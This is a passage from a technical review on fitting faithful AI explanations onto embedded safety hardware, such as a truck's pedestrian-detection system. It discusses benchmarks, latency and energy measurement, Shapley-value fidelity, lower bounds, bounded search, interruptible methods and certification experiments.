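The best example for a benchmark to follow comes from driver monitoring. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) tested six small networks that judge whether a driver's eyes are open. He compiled them for an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and checked that the compiled versions gave the same answers as the originals. After a warm-up, he timed each one 1,000 times. To pass, a network had to process 95% of eye pairs within 33.3 ms. It also had to recognise at least half of the open eyes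 and half of the blinks in each of 21 test conditions with added noise, blur or changed brightness.

Two of the six networks were fast enough, but none passed the second test, so Florez-Zela selected none. A weighted score would still have produced a winner. This empty feasible set is real, unlike the truck's, but it concerns the networks and not their explanations.

He also measured the fidelity of RISE heatmaps, but not how long they took. One of his fidelity tests divides by the difference between the network's scores for the original picture and a baseline picture, so he discarded pictures whose two scores were nearly equal. This left between 18% and 89% of the pictures, depending on the network. A benchmark should report this share, since a fidelity score from a fifth of the pictures may not hold for the rest.

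The 95% limit is too lenient for the truck because, at ten cycles a second, it would allow a late result every two seconds. The benchmark should report the longest time as well as the typical one.

*Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) shows how to measure energy per sample. The researchers ran a network on a related board, recorded the whole board's power, added it up over the run and divided by the number of samples. To find the energy used by the explanation alone, engineers would take this measurement with and without the explanation and subtract.

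Fidelity should be measured on a scale that doesn't change when a new method is added. If each picture is divided into 16 large patches, a workstation can compute the patches' exact Shapley values from all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. At the speed of the computer in Dehghani and colleagues' study, this takes about three minutes per picture, or 15 hours for 300 pictures. A method's score could then be the correlation between its ranking of the patches and the ranking by exact Shapley value. This score favours methods designed to estimate Shapley values, so the benchmark should also report a blurring test.

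A first version could use one Cortex-M7 board, one 8-bit network and these 300 pictures, and report latency, peak memory, energy and fidelity for every method. It would succeed if a second laboratory with the same board ranked the methods in the same order and got figures within about 10% of the original results.

### How little computation could a faithful explanation need?

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) lists faster tools for reasoning about neural networks and approximate explanations with formal guarantees as open problems in this area. The known impossibility result limits how short an explanation can be, but does not apply to computing time.

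For methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs, engineers can derive some bounds themselves. The minimum of 197 passes for 196 patches assumed that every patch might matter. Suppose instead that only k patches matter, and that each pass reveals only whether the network still detects a person. Then p passes can distinguish at most 2ᵖ cases, and the method has to tell apart all the possible sets of k patches:

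2ᵖ ≥ 196! / (k! × (196 − k)!)

For one patch, this gives at least 8 passes. For three patches, there are 1,235,780 possible sets, so the minimum is 21 passes, or just under a second of the truck's processor time. A method that uses the exact score could need fewer passes, because an 8-bit score can take 256 values instead of two.

So the minimum depends heavily on how many patches usually matter. To measure this, engineers could use a workstation to find, for each of 1,000 recorded stops, the smallest number of patches they have to hide before the network stops detecting a person. If three are nearly always enough, it makes sense to look for methods that exploit this.

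Methods that look inside the network need a different kind of proof, which is harder to produce. Any lower bound on computing time must also be tied to a maximum explanation length. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents an algorithm that trades explanation size against the time to find one, so a lower bound for explanations of any size could be far too low for short ones.

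Research on this topic has succeeded when a working method needs at most twice the proven minimum of resources, because little would then be left to gain.

### Putting a limit on a search

Some explanations require a search, such as a counterfactual or the solver's hunt for a conflicting assumption. Control engineers face the same difficulty with controllers that solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) states the task as finding

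τ_max = max τ(θ, q), over all problems θ and all starting states q

Here τ is the execution time, θ describes the problem to solve, and q is the processor's initial state, including the contents of its cache. Applying this to explanations is an inference, and how well it works depends on the model.

A counterfactual for the truck's hydraulics is the nearest set of readings that leads to a different diagnosis, and it is easy to find in a single decision tree. A ten-level tree has 1,024 end points, each reached through ten comparisons, so checking all of them takes 10,240 comparisons. At 30 clock cycles per comparison, a 200 MHz processor needs about 1.5 ms.

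A forest of 30 decision trees with 1,024 leaves each could have up to 1,024³⁰ combinations of leaves, which is too many to check. Research would have to start with this problem. Engineers could write an algorithm to search such a forest, derive an upper bound on its running time, and test it on a Cortex-M7 with a million different readings, both with an empty cache and with a cache full of other data. The attempt would succeed if no run exceeded the bound and the bound was at most twice the longest run. A looser bound would be safe but would waste too much of each cycle.

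### Answers that improve until the time runs out

An interruptible method, or anytime algorithm, has a usable answer ready whenever the program stops it. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) applies the idea to detecting objects in pictures. Its detector must have a valid answer at every moment, improve that answer over time, and eventually settle on one.

Researchers have already built interruptible explanation methods, though not for microcontrollers. The method in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) collects sets of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. If time runs out, it returns the sets found so far, all of them correct. For planning systems, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method that saves time by accepting explanations that are longer than necessary. Longer explanations may suit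 an engineer, but a driver who has only two seconds needs a short one.

Sampling methods also improve gradually as they take more samples. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) estimates Shapley values for robot controllers by adding the inputs in random orders. In a small simulated game where the exact values could be computed, the error shrank with more orders. With 128 orders, the correlation with the exact ranking was above 0.89 in all three scenarios. For 16 patches on the truck, 128 orders would take 128 × 17 = 2,176 passes, or 98 seconds.

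Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of passes. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the part of the score that changes sign when visible and hidden inputs swap places, since the rest cancels out in the Shapley values. But researchers tend to compare such methods using many passes. For an image network with 14 regions, *ShapleyOG* (2026) reports a lowest error of 0.00000084 after 4,096 passes and 0.000000018 after 8,192. On the truck, 4,096 passes would take three minutes, and the driver would accept a much larger error to have an explanation after ten passes.

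A method for the driver could start with two passes, one with the left half of the picture hidden and one with the right half hidden. If the score falls only when the left half is hidden, the display shows "left". These two passes take 0.6 seconds when spread over the spare 15 ms of each cycle. The program then keeps halving the area in the same way, and finds a single patch after 16 passes and 4.8 seconds. If one patch is responsible, the minimum is eight passes, but the second pass at each step checks whether the score falls both times or not at all, as it may when there are people on both sides. In either case, the display should show no direction.

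Interrupting the program is risky if its early answer is wrong and not merely coarse, so the measure of success should include how often the early answer contradicts the final one. A reasonable target is that the half of the image named after 0.6 seconds contains the most important patch in at least 95% of the benchmark images. Researchers could compare methods by averaging each one's fidelity over all the moments at which the program might stop.

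Interruptible methods also make the time limit easier to meet, because a timer can end the search. Engineers then only have to bound the time to the first answer and the longest stretch of execution that can't be interrupted.

### Explanation code that an assessor can accept

Schwammberger defines a correct explanation as one that follows from provably correct models. Engineers could try to meet this standard for the software's part in the wheel-speed stop at 16:20, but she lists explanations for probabilistic AI, which would include the truck's camera network, as an open challenge. SAFEXPLAIN's work on mixing software of different safety levels helps with separation, but an assessor also needs evidence about the explanation routine itself.

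In one experiment, engineers would put a small explanation routine on the same chip as the brake software and insert faults, such as a wrong index, a corrupted heatmap or an endless loop. They would count how many faults delay the brake and how many produce a wrong message. If none of 3,000 faults delayed the brake, the calculation used earlier for test pictures would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults do, provided the inserted faults resemble real ones. An independent assessor would then decide whether to accept the evidence.

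A second experiment would test whether explanations are necessary for validating a model at all, which *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* raises as an open question. Researchers could train several networks with known flaws, such as one that detects safety vests instead of people, and give them to two sets of assessors. Both sets would get the test results, and one would also get heatmaps. If the assessors with heatmaps don't find more flaws in the same time, manufacturers should spend the money for explanations on testing instead.

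### What depends on what

The user study, the benchmark and the experiment with assessors, which needs only a workstation, can all start now. The user study determines what the device has to deliver and how soon, and the benchmark shows how far existing methods fall short of that. Lower bounds come next, because they need an agreed measure of fidelity and can prevent years of work on a method that can't exist. Work on faster and interruptible methods should then concentrate on the remaining gap between what existing methods deliver and what the device needs. The fault experiment comes last, since its evidence applies to one particular routine and engineers would have to repeat much of it after a redesign.

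| Topic | What the literature provides | What is inferred | Result that favours accepting a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User studies | The lack of evidence | The simulator experiment | Drivers decide better only with details that arrive too late |
| Benchmark | Latency and energy protocols, exact Shapley values | Combining them on a microcontroller | Methods stop improving on the same board for years |
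| Lower bounds | Open problems in formal explanation | The pass counts for the truck | The proven minimum exceeds the budget |
| Bounded search | The definition, from control engineering | Its use for explanations | A safe bound takes up time the brake needs |
| Partial answers | Interruptible methods for other tasks | The search by halves | The first reliable answer comes after the driver has to act |
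| Certifiable code | A definition of correctness | Both experiments | The safety evidence costs more than the explanation is worth |

These results differ in strength. A proven minimum above the budget shows that no method can fit, as long as the proof's assumptions and the hardware stay the same. Years without progress on a benchmark are much weaker evidence, because people may have stopped trying. High costs for safety evidence may only mean that the explanation should run on a second chip.

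The user study could also remove the conflict. If drivers make equally safe decisions with a blank display, the manufacturer can drop the driver's explanation and use the 15 ms to record data for the maintenance engineer.
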